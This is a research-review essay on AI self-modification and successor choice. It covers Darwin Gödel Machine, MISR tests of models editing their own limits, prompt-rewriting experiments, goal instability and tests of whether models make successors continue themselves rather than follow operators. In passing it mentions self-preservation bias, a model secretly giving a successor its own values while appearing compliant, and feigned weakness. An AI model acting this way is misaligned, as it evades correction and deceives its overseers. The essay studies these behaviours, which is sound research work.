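Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps its guarantee of being able to learn from any source of data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of everything its self-modifications could lead it to use. An agent without this guarantee may still learn well from the data it encounters. They suggest that an agent should accept a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent's complexity below a cap that depends on how much data it has.

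Accepting such a cap is like turning down an upgrade, so it isn't self-limitation. An agent that had grown too complex for its data might even become more capable by shrinking, because it would predict new cases better.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces proof with testing, because most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial in practice. Its system consists of programs that use a language model to write software. Each program can edit the code that determines how it uses the model, but the model itself never changes.

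At each iteration, one program reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system then gives the new program ten programming tasks. Programs that pass this stage get another 50, and the most successful go on to a set of 200. After 80 iterations, the best program solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

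The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. It favours versions with high scores and few offspring when choosing which to modify next, but any version can be chosen. Two ancestors of the best program on SWE-bench, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than the versions they came from. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without an archive, always modifying the latest working version, it did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

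The stronger versions stay in the archive, so the system loses nothing by trying a weaker one. The researchers, not the programs, set the rule in advance for choosing which version to build on. The programs therefore weren't weakening themselves in order to become stronger later. Each was trying to improve itself, and some of the failed attempts happened to be good starting points.

An agent with room for only one version of itself would have to give up its present design to try another. Suppose the maximiser makes 50 million paperclips a year and can't improve its present design. It could switch to a weaker design that makes 40 million a year and might lead, after a year, to one that makes 80 million. Over ten years, staying as it is yields 500 million paperclips. Switching yields 760 million if the better design appears and 400 million if it doesn't, so the maximiser should switch if the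 chance of success is above about 28 per cent. This would be self-limitation, though the maximiser would aim for it to be temporary.

Later systems extend this idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for whole *clades*, each consisting of an ancestor and its descendants. Such a measure could rank a weak program with strong descendants above a strong program with weak ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses "hyperagents" that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. But in those experiments too, researchers fixed the methods for selecting and evaluating versions.

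Tests can also stop an agent from weakening itself by mistake. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports on agents that edit their own neural network parameters. An agent with 4 billion parameters tested itself 15 times with and without its edit. It did clearly worse with the edit in 14 of those tests, so it withdrew the edit. A 9-billion-parameter agent edited itself without asking for any tests, and its edit failed a final check. Only a 27-billion-parameter agent found an edit worth keeping, a small change to one layer that reduced a habit wasting about a third of its steps.

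The 4-billion agent had misjudged its own edit, much like the agents in Tětek and colleagues' model, but it found out in time. But a test can only detect losses that appear while it is running, so a successor that worked perfectly for 66 steps before failing would pass any shorter test.

Testing also takes a lot of computing when an AI is developing a whole new model. In one example from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), training a model with 486 million parameters, tiny by current standards, takes about 45 hours on a single advanced chip. An AI can't test every idea when each test takes that long, so it has to predict which ones will work. The paper describes this kind of research judgement as a bottleneck, partly because a change that helps one model may not help another. It proposes training the AI using a second language model that predicts the results of experiments,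 but errors in those predictions could also lead the AI to choose the wrong changes.

### What language models do with their own settings

*MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) tested whether language models would change their own settings when a task required it. One task asked a model to solve more arithmetic problems than it could finish within its message limit, so it had to find a settings file and raise the limit. In another task, the model responded too slowly to finish in time and had to edit a file to speed itself up. At the hardest level, an edit that broke certain rules would shut the model down, and the model could learn those rules only by reading another file first.

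The models had ten attempts at each task, and none passed the hardest level. The leading models could almost always solve the underlying problems, and could change their settings about half the time when told how. They mainly struggled to realise without help that they needed to change them. These were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we can't tell from these results what current models can do. The self-modification tasks also gave models a reason only to remove limits on themselves, not to add them.

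Other experiments let models decide when to stop improving. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model had nine runs, some with the goal of making itself better, some with the goal of making itself happier, and some with no goal. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all nine, while GPT-4o did so in only one. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs to 101 versions, and the model was still elaborating its instructions at the end.

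A model that stops revising itself isn't necessarily limiting itself. In the runs without a goal, a model could write instructions that would weaken it, but it had no task that weakness would have helped it do. Stopping depended more on which model it was than on what Stroganov asked it to do, which suggests that the behaviour came largely from habits learned in training rather than from weighing the benefits of another revision.

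A model might also change its goals as a side effect of becoming better at planning. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that a good planner has to notice when a strategy is failing and reconsider the aims behind it. If it also reconsiders its highest aims, it may abandon the goal its designers gave it. In preliminary tests of older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they found that more capable models tended to reconsider more and have less stable preferences.

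### Which successors do models choose?

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are the company's own, and the second relies on ratings made by its own models. People still supervised the work, so the figures don't show what kind of successor Claude would build if it could choose.

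Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked models to make such a choice in an imagined scenario. The model has developed a much more capable successor, which has no goals or preferences yet, and will retire once the successor is in use. It can train the successor to be a continuation of itself, to put the old model's instructions first, or to follow the operator (whoever is in charge of the system). Five models that anyone can download and modify chose to have it follow the operator 96 per cent of the time.

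Hao and Ho then trained versions of these models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to when a model uses it. The dialogues contained no preferences. Versions that learned to identify with their goal, their preferences or their family of models chose to make the successor their continuation between 43 and 48 per cent of the time. Those that learned to identify with their exact parameters, or with the program currently running, still chose the operator about 85 per cent of the time.

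The answers also depended on the options offered. In another scenario, the models could pass on their own preferences or give the successor different ones, but could not choose to follow the operator. Even the original models then passed on their own preferences 98 per cent of the time. All of these were multiple-choice questions about imagined situations.

The scenarios also leave out the risk that training will go wrong, which might make an agent distrust a smarter successor. The model can choose what its successor will be like, and every option is more capable than the model.

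Other recent tests are about loyalty or self-preservation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question in which a model can secretly give its successor its own values while making the successor appear to follow the official ones. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models performance results and asks whether a company should replace them with a new system. In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents do build successors, over ten generations and without a performance score, but their task is to improve. No published test seems to offer a model a weaker successor as a means to a goal.

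A test of this kind would need to give the model a clear goal and make a weaker successor the best way to achieve it. For example, researchers could put a model in charge of a simulated factory whose customers buy only from machines they can fully inspect. The model could hand control to a very capable program that the customers can't understand or to a simple one that they can. The researchers would also need a version in which the customers don't care whether they can inspect the machine, to check that the model doesn't just prefer simple programs. They would also have to check for feigned weakness, for instance by looking for a hidden copy of the more capable program.
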